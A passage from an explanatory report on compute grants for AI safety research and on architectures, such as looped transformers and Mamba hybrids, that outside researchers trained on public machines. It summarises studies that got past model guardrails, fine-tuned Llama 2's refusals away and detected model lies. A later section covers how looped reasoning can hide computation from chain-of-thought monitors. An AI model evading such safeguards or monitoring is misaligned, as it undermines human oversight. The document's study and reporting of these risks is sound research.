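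None of these routes pays salaries. Innovator and the open call also require the leader of an academic project to be a lecturer or equivalent, so a doctoral student with an unusual idea needs a senior colleague to lead the project. Subsidy rules require companies to contribute money. In the open call, compute may make up at most 70% of a small company's costs for early-stage research. If a small AI safety company won 500,000 GPU-hours worth £1 million, it would have to spend at least £430,000 of its own money on staff and other costs.

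### Whether a safer design would qualify

The government emphasised safety when it announced the programme in 2023. Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, said Dawn would "cement our place as a world-leader in AI safety", as UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* reported. None of the three larger calls since then has listed safety as a priority, although a safety project could qualify for some of them.

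The first of these calls, the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), came from the Sovereign AI Unit, a UK government body that supports British AI research and companies. It invited university and public-sector researchers to propose short projects in fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, or defence and national security. Work on a new architecture would clearly count as fundamental AI research, though the Unit was particularly interested in embodied AI, which controls robots and other physical systems. A study of why models deceive people could plausibly count too.

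The practical conditions were harder to meet. The call was open only from 30 June to 7 July 2025. Applicants had to show that they had already used GPUs for frontier AI research and that they were held back by a lack of compute rather than expertise. A well-equipped laboratory with a project ready could do this in a week, but someone with an untested idea for a safer design probably couldn't, and would have done better to start with Gateway.

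Innovator, which closed in January 2026, was the best fit for new architectures. Its list of possible topics began with novel algorithms, and UKRI said it wanted "disruptive thinking and early-stage innovation". Assessors asked whether a project could advance the understanding of AI, a test that a good safety study could meet well. UKRI also particularly wanted projects that served the government's five missions: economic growth, the health service, safer streets, opportunity and clean energy. An architecture that was easier to inspect would help with these only indirectly, for example by making medical AI more trustworthy.

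The 2026 open call had the most compute and the narrowest purpose. Its priorities came from the government's AI for Science strategy and included fusion energy, materials, medicine, engineering biology and quantum technology. Another priority, AI for scientific discovery, covered "development of novel algorithms and software tools", so a new architecture could qualify if its inventors showed how scientists would use it. Scientist AI would fit well, because it is designed to explain and predict. Supporters of weight-sparse transformers could argue that scientists need models whose workings they can understand. A study of whether chatbots mislead their users would be much harder to fit to these priorities.

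The selection criteria were also in tension. Assessors looked for ambition and novelty as well as "highly credible research outcomes". Applicants had to show that they had used GPUs before and could make progress only with more of them.

In both Innovator and the open call, UKRI used an unusual selection method in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals, about five each. UKRI divided the applicants into pools so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking down a rival. The scores placed each proposal in one of three tiers. Proposals in the top tier had priority, and UKRI could use a partly random draw to choose among those in the middle tier until the compute ran out.

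The draw could help unorthodox designs, because a committee choosing between otherwise similar proposals may favour the familiar one. But a proposal must first score well enough to enter the draw, and many of the reviewers in the open call were probably scientists who wanted to use AI in their own fields. They would have had little reason to care whether an architecture was easier to align. Safety researchers can instead apply to the Alignment Project, a separate programme of the government's AI Security Institute.

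The government can also pause access to the machines for urgent national needs. A team that saves its model regularly would lose little work, but an interruption could still delay a long training run.

### Start-ups on the same machines

Academics share Isambard-AI with companies that the government hopes will grow. Sovereign AI is now a £500 million fund that invests in British start-ups and helps them in other ways, such as with fast visas. Each company in its portfolio can receive up to one million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, nearly seven times the limit for an Innovator project.

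The fund began with an equity investment in Callosum and compute for six other companies. If all six received the maximum, they would use about an eighth of Isambard-AI's yearly supply, or three-quarters as much as the open call offered to the whole country. A few more rounds of this size would take up a large share of the machine unless the government expanded it.

This does not necessarily take compute away from alternative designs. One of the six, Odyssey, develops world models, which private investors also support. Callosum builds the systems that run advanced AI, and Doubleword aims to make running it cheaper. Start-ups can also get a design adopted more easily than universities can, because they can sell it themselves. But a fund that invests for growth will tend to choose designs with commercial prospects, which need public help least. The University of Bristol does not mention safety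 in its descriptions of any of the seven companies.

### Evidence on results and demand

In February 2025 a notice on Contracts Finder (2025) announced a contract to evaluate the programme, then estimated to cost £250 million. The evaluators were to find out whether the programme had improved public access to compute and met its other policy objectives. The government published the first report, by the consultancy London Economics, in November 2026. It covers the machines' construction and first phase of operation, and draws partly on a survey of users.

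Salmon reports that London Economics called the speed of construction "remarkable" compared with other government projects. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. The great majority of surveyed users thought the benefits were worth the time and resources needed for access. About two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

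These results are good evidence that researchers wanted the machines and could use them. The number of projects is a poor measure of the size of the experiments, since a Gateway project with a few thousand GPU-hours counts as much as a project with a million. The survey result is hard to interpret because "innovations, products or services" could include anything from a new training method to an internal software tool. Users who receive free compute also have an interest in saying it was useful, and those with good results may be more likely to answer.

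Even if every answer were accurate, the survey could not show how much difference the machines made. Suppose 40% of users produced something new, but 30% would have done so anyway with rented GPUs or a university cluster. The programme would then have caused new results for only 10% of users. To estimate how many would have succeeded anyway, evaluators need a comparison group of similar researchers who did not get access.

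UKRI's random draws between equally scored proposals could provide a comparison group, because chance alone decides which teams get the compute. Evaluators could follow the winning and losing teams for several years and compare what they published, which designs they tested and whether any company used the results. They would probably have to combine several calls to get enough teams, but the comparison would be far more informative than another survey.

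A companion report estimates that Britain's public investments in AI compute, which go beyond the AI Research Resource, will return six pounds to the economy for every pound spent. If officials use such estimates to decide which projects deserve computing time, a design that mainly reduces accidents will look worse than one that produces sales.

According to the evaluation, the machines had enough capacity for their users during the period it covers, but London Economics warned that new allocations, especially to Sovereign AI's start-ups, meant demand was starting to look "constrained by system capacity". More competition for computing time would probably hurt speculative architectures first, because a reviewer with fewer hours to award has more reason to choose a project that seems certain to work.

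Forecasts of future demand are much less reliable. Another consultancy, Technopolis, estimated that the UK currently needs 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. Supplying even 33 billion hours would take almost four million H100s running all year, more than a fifth of Stanford HAI's estimate of the world's AI compute. Technopolis also estimated that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand, which would be at least five billion hours a year, 100 times what Isambard-AI can supply. These totals are far too high unless they count something much broader than time on AI chips.

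Technopolis's survey gives a useful picture of where people get compute, although it probably over-represents users of the national machines. Almost half of the respondents used local or private clusters, and companies relied heavily on commercial cloud services. National facilities supplied just under a third of academic use. A British academic with a new design therefore depends on the AI Research Resource more than a company does, but most academic computing happens elsewhere.

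### New laboratories at Oxford and UCL

The AI Research Resource awards only computing time, so someone else has to pay the researchers. In June 2026 the government announced up to £60 million over six years for two university laboratories that will work on the fundamentals of AI. According to UKRI, each will receive about £8 million at first and more after an assessment in autumn 2026.

University College London leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh as partners. Gen AI Hub's *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible* says the scheme aims to rethink how AI works and learns. SOFAIR will develop open-source AI that can run on widely available hardware. Government Technology's *£60m for AI development at two new University labs* says this hardware could include ordinary consumer computers. It adds that the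 two laboratories will also look for ways to train AI without vast centralised computing power. If they succeed, other outsiders will need less public compute to test their ideas.

The Oxford-led British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) has an even more explicit mandate to pursue alternatives. UKRI's announcement describes its focus as "new paradigms for learning, rather than only scaling existing methods". It also expresses hope that academic research can shape the future of the field, which is close to the argument for steering AI with public compute. Researchers from Imperial College London and UCL will take part, and according to Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, the Imperial team will develop tools that go beyond large language models.

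The remit therefore includes new paradigms, but it is less clear how safety fits in. UKRI says BOLD will look for ways of building AI that are more efficient, more open and "better aligned with human needs", which could mean technical alignment or simply usefulness. The University of Oxford (2026) names AI safety among the strengths that won it the award, but the applications it lists are education, transport, healthcare and scientific discovery. Open-ended learning usually means that a system keeps finding new things to learn instead of working through a fixed set of tasks. Such a system could be harder to predict than a standard language model, and it is almost the opposite of Scientist AI, whose Predictor learns only from fixed data.

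BOLD plans to test many early ideas quickly and scale up the most promising, as a programme to find better architectures would have to. BOLD will also release its model weights, training software and evaluation tools. Other researchers could then run safety tests on a new kind of model without first paying to train one.

The laboratories should have enough compute for serious tests. UKPOL's *Government Backs New AI Research Labs With Up To £60 Million* reports that they will get access to large-scale computing power. *AMD supports frontier AI research with University of Oxford* (Sencicle, 2026) reports that AMD signed a memorandum with Oxford in August to explore giving BOLD up to £5 million of compute. At £2 per GPU-hour, that would be 2.5 million GPU-hours, more than any single project could request in the open call. With that much compute, BOLD could include alignability among the tests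 it uses to decide which ideas to scale up, but its published aims do not commit it to doing so.

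## Compute grants for safety researchers

Safety projects compete with fusion, medicine and start-ups for time on national machines. Several charities, companies and government bodies offer compute or credits specifically for AI safety, so applicants don't have to promise a scientific discovery or a product. Most of these schemes are much smaller than the national ones, and some have terms that rule out training a new kind of model.

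### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, lets safety researchers use its own cluster of A100s for free and employs a team to help them. In 2025 it described a cluster of 256 chips. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page now gives the number as 80. If an A100 counts as a third of an H100, the yearly supply is at most:

80 chips × 8,760 hours ÷ 3 ≈ 234,000 H100-hours

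That is about 0.5% of Isambard-AI's capacity. It would cover 11 thorough tests of unfamiliar architectures at a billion parameters, if no one else used the cluster. Training one model with eight billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens would occupy all 80 chips for about six months, compared with two months for the original 256.

Access has also been narrow. The Center for AI Safety gave priority to professors because capacity was limited, and it closed its application form to new applicants, according to its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*. In 2025 the center accepted new outside users only if they held an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google head Eric Schmidt. Schmidt Sciences had chosen its first 27 safety projects to develop methods for testing and evaluating large models, according to its *New $10 Million AI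 Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). A researcher who wanted to train a new architecture would have fitted that programme poorly, and without the grant could not have applied to use the cluster.

The Center for AI Safety names 16 professors among the cluster's users, at universities including Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. It also lists 53 papers and projects and describes eight of them. Andy Zou and colleagues found an automatic way to get past the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other models. Pranav Gade and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining Meta's Llama 2 until it refused fewer than 1% of harmful instructions. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector that asks a model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie and uses the answers to judge whether the model lied.

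Three more of the eight concern language models. One is a benchmark with 13 measures of ethical behaviour, such as whether a model deceives or seeks power. Another tests GPT models for toxicity, bias, privacy and similar problems. In the third, Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A. The last two are about computer security, one on methods for detecting Android malware and the other on a dataset of vulnerable source code.

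### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. It drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That averages about £450,000 a project, within a range of £50,000 to £1 million.

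Unlike NAIRR and the British AI Research Resource, the Alignment Project can pay salaries. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says successful applicants may receive a mix of cash, advice from researchers and cloud credits for training and scaling models. At the launch, the UK government announced that Amazon would donate up to £5 million of these credits. At £2 per GPU-hour, the full £5 million would buy 2.5 million hours, or about 42,000 for each of the 60 projects if shared equally. That is twice what a thorough billion-parameter test takes, although Amazon's prices may well be higher. For a design that needs 100 times as much compute as a transformer, one such test would use up most of the £5 million.

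The scope includes new designs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two goals, which are to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that don't try. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute says it deliberately chose research areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates.

Two of the three awards the institute describes in detail involve a new design or training method. One went to LawZero for Scientist AI. It covers a system that tracks where web data came from and how much to trust it. This is the data-rewriting step for which Bengio and colleagues had not provided a complete algorithm. LawZero also plans to have the Explainer and the Predictor communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning.

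The other went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are working on the optimiser, the procedure that sets how a model's weights change at each training step. Today's optimisers produce good models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour is supposed to follow a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a meaningful scale, along with a change to the transformer's attention blocks, the parts that compare tokens. It will also examine whether developers could use the method to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and toward more complex, aligned ones.

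If this worked, companies could adopt it far more easily than Scientist AI, because they could keep the transformer and change how they train it. But even if researchers knew the distribution of an optimiser's solutions, they would need much more work to determine which of those solutions are safe.

The third award went to economists, including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for work on rules and incentives around AI systems. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more awards. Benjamin Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and a team led by John Duchi will study what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

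The Alignment Project's schedule suits theory and short experiments better than building a new kind of model. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) recommends 6 to 24 months for most projects and 4 to 6 months for those the institute funds directly. Some applicants asked how they could recruit anyone when work had to begin within two weeks of the funding decision. Four months is about enough time to test a language model for deception, but not to hire an engineer, tune an unfamiliar architecture and train it at several sizes.

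A team that missed the first round may also have a long wait for another. The UK AI Security Institute had planned a second round for summer 2026, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme as unlikely that year, though other academic grants will follow.

### Credits from AI companies

Companies mostly give outside safety researchers access to finished models. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits for its API, the service programmers use to send requests to its models. The credits work with any of its public models and expire after 12 months, and OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter. Researchers must still follow its usage policies, so someone who tests how a model responds to harmful requests could lose access and have to appeal.

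Anthropic also gives free API credits for safety and alignment research, but these don't include access to unreleased or experimental models. Both schemes help researchers measure how a model behaves, but are much less useful for working out why, since an API doesn't normally show what happens inside the network.

Thinking Machines, a start-up that has released the weights of its Inkling models, is more generous. In August 2026 it offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models (training finished models further). The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists topics that include safeguards that survive later training, why training on a narrow bad habit sometimes makes a model misbehave much more widely, and how the robustness of safeguards changes with architecture. Researchers can study the last topic by comparing existing models, but they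 can't use Tinker to train a new design from scratch.

The restriction to model access matters more than the size of the grants. At $1.50 to $3 per hour, $1,000 would rent 330 to 670 H100-hours, enough to run ArchSpace's simplest comparison at least three times. A grant of $50,000 would rent 17,000 to 33,000 hours, about enough for a thorough test at a billion parameters. For no more money, companies could support early work on new architectures by giving researchers time on chips instead of model access. Google does lend its own AI chips through its TPU Research Cloud, which is open to machine-learning research in general.

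*AI labs can boost external safety research*, a post written around the time of GPT-4o, listed other ways companies had given researchers access to their models. OpenAI had shared GPT-4 with a few safety researchers before release and let some fine-tune it. Google and Meta had published the weights of Gemma and Llama, which lets researchers examine and alter those models directly.

### Schmidt Sciences and the Garnet supercomputer

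The largest charitable investment in computing power is for science generally. In November 2026 the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois announced a $334 million grant from Schmidt Sciences for a supercomputer called Garnet. The grant is about nine times the Alignment Project's entire fund. Garnet should open in mid-2027 as the largest part of the Schmidt Science Computing Network, which also includes machines at Johns Hopkins and the University of Chicago. It will start with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

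NCSA has not said how many chips Garnet will have. NSF's Horizon has a budget of nearly half a billion dollars and 4,000 Blackwells. If Schmidt's money buys chips at the same rate, Garnet would have about 2,700 Blackwells, equivalent to 6,700 H100s and somewhat more computing power than Isambard-AI. This estimate is crude because the two budgets may cover different things.

Garnet will serve researchers around the world, with some time reserved for those at Illinois. NCSA (2026) lists fields including artificial intelligence, astrophysics, and the biological and climate sciences. The list doesn't mention safety, but a safety project should be eligible in principle as AI research.

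Better evidence comes from Schmidt's own safety programme. In its 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI, Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to more than $5 million in the other, for projects of one to three years. Applicants could ask for money to rent compute or for time on Schmidt's own machines. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes a smaller Schmidt call, on detecting deception in language models, that offered the same choice. Schmidt already gives safety researchers access to its computers, so it will probably give them access to Garnet too. Nobody has promised safety research a fixed share, but even 2% of a machine of the size estimated above would be about 1.2 million H100-hours a year, five times what the Center for AI Safety's cluster can now supply.

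A $5 million grant is also large enough for unusual designs. It would pay for between 1.7 and 3.3 million H100-hours, and thoroughly testing a design with a 100-fold overhead takes about two million. But such designs are hard to fit to the research agenda, which covers misalignment in frontier systems, ways to measure and correct it, and oversight of systems more capable than people. Reviewers want a plausible argument that a project will reduce risks from frontier AI. The inventors of a new architecture can make that argument only if companies might use the design, which they can't show until they have done the research. They could cite one line in the agenda about ways to control what AI systems learn as well as what they say.

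Smaller charities also offer compute. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* combine grants, office space and computing for researchers willing to work from its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

### How much of the work trains a different kind of model

The table covers 17 safety projects: the eight that the Center for AI Safety describes, the four safety projects among the 12 NAIRR projects counted earlier, and the five Alignment Project awards described above. A project counts as work on existing models if it tests, attacks, explains, compresses or fine-tunes models that build on the standard transformer. It counts as work on new designs if it develops a different architecture or a different basic method of training. Pure theory, datasets and security tools count as neither.

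| Programme | Existing models | New designs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety cluster | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| NAIRR safety projects | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment Project | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Of the two new designs, Silverstein and Ganguli's is borderline, because their optimiser would train a nearly ordinary transformer. Under a stricter rule, only Scientist AI would count.

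The overall ratio of ten to two is weak evidence, because funders and press offices chose which projects to describe. The AI Security Institute picked its three to show the range of its portfolio, which favours unusual projects. The entries also differ in kind, since those from the Center for AI Safety are mostly finished papers, while the Alignment Project's are plans. Still, none of the 12 projects from the two programmes that award only compute trains a new kind of model. Both projects that do come from the programme that also pays salaries and explicitly asks for safer designs. Five awards are too few to show much about the other 55, but the institute has published the full list, so anyone could extend the count.

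### Whether safety researchers have the balance right

Researchers have good reasons to prefer existing models. Gade and colleagues needed only a few hundred dollars to show that Meta's safeguards were easy to remove, and their result came up in a US Senate forum on AI. Training a capable model of a new design can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the design may never be used outside the laboratory. Some methods developed on transformers would also work on whatever replaces them. For example, a lie detector that relies only on asking questions should in principle work on any model that can answer them.

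The strength of this argument depends on which costs a funder counts. Suppose, using invented figures, that a study of an existing model uses $1,000 of compute and has a 50% chance of being useful, while a new design uses $100,000 and has a 1% chance of being adopted. If the funder counts only compute, an adopted design must be worth 5,000 useful studies to break even. But if each project also needs a researcher for a year, at about $100,000, the new design costs only about twice as much in total and breaks even at about 100 useful studies. A programme that grants only GPU-hours has reason to count only compute, which makes new designs look much worse than they do to a funder that pays for everything.

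The main reply is that nobody else will pay for the second kind of research. Companies already study their own models, with better access than any outsider gets, and they have a commercial reason to find many of the faults. They have much less reason to compare a transformer with a design that would cost them more to run. A tenth study of how to get past a chatbot's guardrails also probably adds less than the first did, while nobody has yet run a proper comparison for most safer designs. Some companies seem to accept part of this. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

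But "nobody else" is too strong. Two governments have committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, so Scientist AI would survive without an Alignment Project grant of at most about £1 million. Companies also neglect some research on existing models. Meta had little reason to pay anyone to strip the safeguards from Llama 2, and independent tests of this kind are valuable partly because the developer doesn't control them.

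The reply works best for a small team with an early idea and no famous founder. Such a team needs perhaps 20,000 H100-hours and a year or two of salary. That is well within the Alignment Project's £1 million limit, but the project isn't taking applications.

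## What outside researchers have built with granted compute, and what industry adopted

Most outside researchers study existing models, but a few have had enough compute to train an unusual design at a useful size, and companies have adopted some of the results. In the clearest case involving a public supercomputer, the design may make models harder to monitor.

### Recurrent depth

A standard transformer passes each token through its layers once, so it does the same amount of computation for an easy token as for a hard one. To do more computation, it has to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and use them as input. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, can instead pass a token through the same layers several times before it produces any text.

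Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has only eight layers. Two turn the text into an internal representation, four form a block that repeats, and two turn the result into a prediction. The model starts with a working state of random numbers. Each loop updates that state and also takes in the original representation of the text, which keeps the process stable. The effective depth after r loops is:

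2 + 4r + 2 layers

With 32 loops, the text goes through 132 layers. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of about 32, so that the model would work with few loops or many.

The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme supplied time on Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge. The main run used 4,096 GPUs at once and covered 795 billion tokens in 21 sessions of up to 12 hours. Because of the loops, the usual rule for estimating FLOP would be far too low here. Geiping and colleagues say the model needs nearly as much computation in training as an ordinary one with 32 billion parameters, which gives:

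6 × 32 billion × 795 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 106,000 H100-hours, a little less than an ordinary eight-billion-parameter model needs for 3.5 trillion tokens.

The team had enough compute for only one full run, and needed three attempts to get it started. In small models, every arrangement of the normalisation layers, which keep signals at a steady size, had worked about equally well. At full size, the first attempt stalled because the loops made the internal state the same for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the loops and predicted text no better with 32 than with one. Different normalisation and a lower learning rate fixed both problems, which the researchers probably would not have discovered without a large allocation.

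The finished model solved up to 42% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, when run with 32 loops, and none with a single loop. OLMo-7B, an open transformer with twice as many parameters and three times as much training data, solved 7%, while the newer OLMo 2 solved 66%. The looped model was much weaker on factual knowledge, scoring 31% on a broad multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%.

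To see how much the loops contributed, Geiping and colleagues trained an otherwise identical model that went through the block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model solved 10% of the mathematics problems and the other model 2%. But the looped model did about nine times as much computation per token, so the comparison does not show that looping is a better use of compute. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) summarises comparisons at equal compute, in which looped models do worse than unlooped ones at predicting text and recalling facts but match or outperform them on reasoning.

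Geiping and colleagues presented reasoning without words as an advantage because some kinds of reasoning are hard to express in language. It is a drawback for safety, because companies read models' chains of thought to catch AI agents taking unauthorised actions, and they can't read the computation inside a loop in the same way. In July 2025, five months after the looped model appeared, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Yoshua Bengio, recommended that developers of frontier models consider how their decisions affect this kind of monitoring. An ordinary review of scientific merit would not have led INCITE's reviewers to consider the same question.

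### Looped models in industry

The companies that have adopted looping use far fewer loops. In July 2026 the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin released a looped model trained on 28 trillion tokens, with three billion parameters excluding those that encode its vocabulary. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that two passes through the layers gave the best trade-off, because more passes made training much slower and less stable for little benefit. Counting both passes, training took about 10^24 FLOP, nearly seven times as much as the run on Frontier.

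Looping is attractive because it can make a model more capable without increasing the memory its weights take up. But a second pass nearly doubles the computation per token, as the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) adds that each loop delays the answer, and that the memory a model needs for the preceding text normally grows with the number of loops.

OpenAI may be the most important adopter. In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that the company's Astra model was a looped transformer. The Information likened the approach to the one Geiping and colleagues had introduced, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post on an AI safety forum. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI's researchers replied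 that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had also co-authored the 2025 paper on monitoring.

Safety researchers disagree about how much this matters. Raschka calls looping a small tweak and argues that a larger ordinary model would also do more of its reasoning out of sight. The forum post makes a similar point, that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. But a company could train a model with a few loops and add more later with little further training, whereas adding layers to a finished model is difficult. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has compared this to a dial. Several experts in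 Kahn's article worried more about other companies copying the technique and taking it further than about Astra itself.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that as models get better at predicting text, they also get better at reasoning without writing anything down, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence for the first finding. Monitoring would therefore become harder even if everyone kept the standard transformer, but some architecture changes can make this happen faster.

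It is hard to say how much of this uptake public compute caused. Looping is an old idea, and Google researchers had built a looped transformer by 2018. Geiping and colleagues showed that it could work at billions of parameters, and they released their code, data and some intermediate versions of the model, so others could avoid repeating the two failed attempts. This probably sped up adoption, but companies with far larger clusters could have run the same experiment. OpenAI has not confirmed where its design came from.

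### State-space and linear-attention layers

Work on replacing attention, the transformer's central mechanism, has had a clearer influence on industry. Each attention layer compares every new token with all earlier ones, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons per layer, or 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and five billion for 100,000. The model must also store information about every earlier token, so long texts use a lot of memory.

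A state-space layer keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it once per token:

hₜ = Aₜ × hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ × xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ × hₜ

Here xₜ is the input from token t, hₜ is the memory after that token, and yₜ is the layer's output. A controls how much of the old memory the layer keeps, B how much of the new token it adds, and C which parts of the memory it uses. If A were always 0.9, only about 0.5% of a token's contribution would remain after 50 more tokens. Mamba, which Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon and Tri Dao of Princeton introduced in December 2023, lets all three depend on the current token, so the model can keep a name in memory for a long time and discard filler words immediately.

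Linear attention does much the same job. In ordinary attention, each token has a key, used to match it with later tokens, and a value, which holds its content. A linear-attention layer adds all these pairs into one table of fixed size instead of storing them separately. Both approaches need much less computation for long texts, but their fixed memory can't hold every detail of a long document. A model built only from such layers may fail to retrieve a phone number that appeared 20 pages earlier.

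The early research was small enough for universities. Gu had worked on state-space models as a doctoral student at Stanford. The largest model in the original Mamba experiments had 2.8 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3,500 H100-hours. But the project had links to industry, since Dao was also chief scientist at Together AI, which rents out GPUs.

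Nvidia invested next. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), a team led by Roger Waleffe that included Gu and Dao trained three eight-billion-parameter models on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. One was a transformer, one used only Mamba-2 layers in place of attention, and one was a hybrid with a few attention layers. The pure Mamba-2 model did well on many tasks but fell behind at copying from the text or learning from examples in it. The hybrid beat the transformer by an average of 2.65 points across 12 language tasks, and the team predicted it could generate text up to eight times as fast.

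The hybrid ran at 29.9% of peak speed on 1,024 H100s, so its training would have taken about 160,000 GPU-hours. If the other two models ran at 40% of peak, the rate assumed in other estimates, each would have taken about 120,000. The comparison therefore used about 400,000 GPU-hours, or $600,000 to $1.2 million at $1.50 to $3 per hour. A university group could not have done this on its own machines, but a large public award could have covered it.

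Nvidia then built its own models this way. The eight-billion-parameter version of Nemotron-H has 52 blocks, of which only four use attention, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Another 24 are Mamba-2 blocks, and the remaining 24 process each token separately. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that the models match or exceed the accuracy of open transformers of similar size and generate text up to three times as fast.

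Other companies followed with their own versions. IBM used Mamba-2 layers in its Granite 4.0 models in 2025. Alibaba combined linear attention with ordinary attention in Qwen3-Next and then in Qwen3.5. One of the baselines in Wang and colleagues' tests is based on Qwen3.5, so those tests already compare new architectures with a hybrid. Researchers at MIT and Nvidia developed the linear-attention method in these Qwen models, building on earlier university work in Switzerland.

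The Chinese company MiniMax used linear attention in a very large model in January 2025, then returned to ordinary attention in its M2 model that autumn. Its researchers said that hybrid models had looked fine on standard tests but were worse at multi-step reasoning at large scale. Alibaba made the opposite choice at about the same time, so even companies that can afford large experiments don't always agree on how to interpret them.

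Outsiders can copy these architectures more easily than they can check the companies' results. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reproduced Nvidia's 52-block arrangement exactly, but had to use a different mixture of training data because Nvidia had not released the exact one.

### Apertus, a standard design on a public machine

Switzerland has shown that a public machine can handle a much larger training run. Apertus is a family of open language models from the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its developers trained the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens using the Alps supercomputer, which has the same kind of chips as Isambard-AI. In *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) describe this as the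 first achievement of its kind in academia at that size.

By the usual rule, the run took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4.4 million GPU-hours at 40% of peak speed. The true number was probably higher, since large runs lose time to faults and restarts. Even 4.4 million GPU-hours is nearly twice Horizon's largest leadership award and three times the maximum in Britain's open call.

*Apertus* (2025) reports that the supercomputing centre granted the compute to the Swiss AI Initiative, which had started with more than ten million GPU-hours on Alps for a group of related projects. Swiss institutions could therefore plan one very large run together, whereas in an open competition they would have had to win several awards in a row.

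Alps was built for science in general, and Coles and colleagues describe how engineers had to remove storage bottlenecks and stabilise the network that connects the chips before long training runs would work. Staff from Nvidia, which supplied the chips, and HPE, which supplied the machine, helped. Most universities have no comparable team, so the same number of GPU-hours elsewhere might have produced a much smaller model.

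Apertus is a fairly conventional transformer, though its developers changed the optimiser, the function inside each neuron and the training objective. The new objective, Goldfish loss, is the change most relevant to safety. It leaves some tokens out of the calculation so that the model never learns a whole passage word for word. This makes the model less likely to repeat private or copyrighted text, which the developers wanted because they aimed to comply with European law. Several of the researchers behind the looped model had developed Goldfish loss at the University of Maryland.

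A project meant to give a country a usable language model has good reason to avoid risky architectures, because a failed run would waste months of computing time. The run shows that a public supercomputer could also train an alternative design at this size, if someone had already tested it thoroughly at a smaller scale.

### Chips lent by Google

Companies can also provide compute. Google lends its AI chips, called TPUs, through the TPU Research Cloud. In 2021 Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki of EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, used it to train GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. They trained it on about 400 billion tokens using 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, equivalent to 10,000 H100-hours, the size of the largest Gateway award in Britain.

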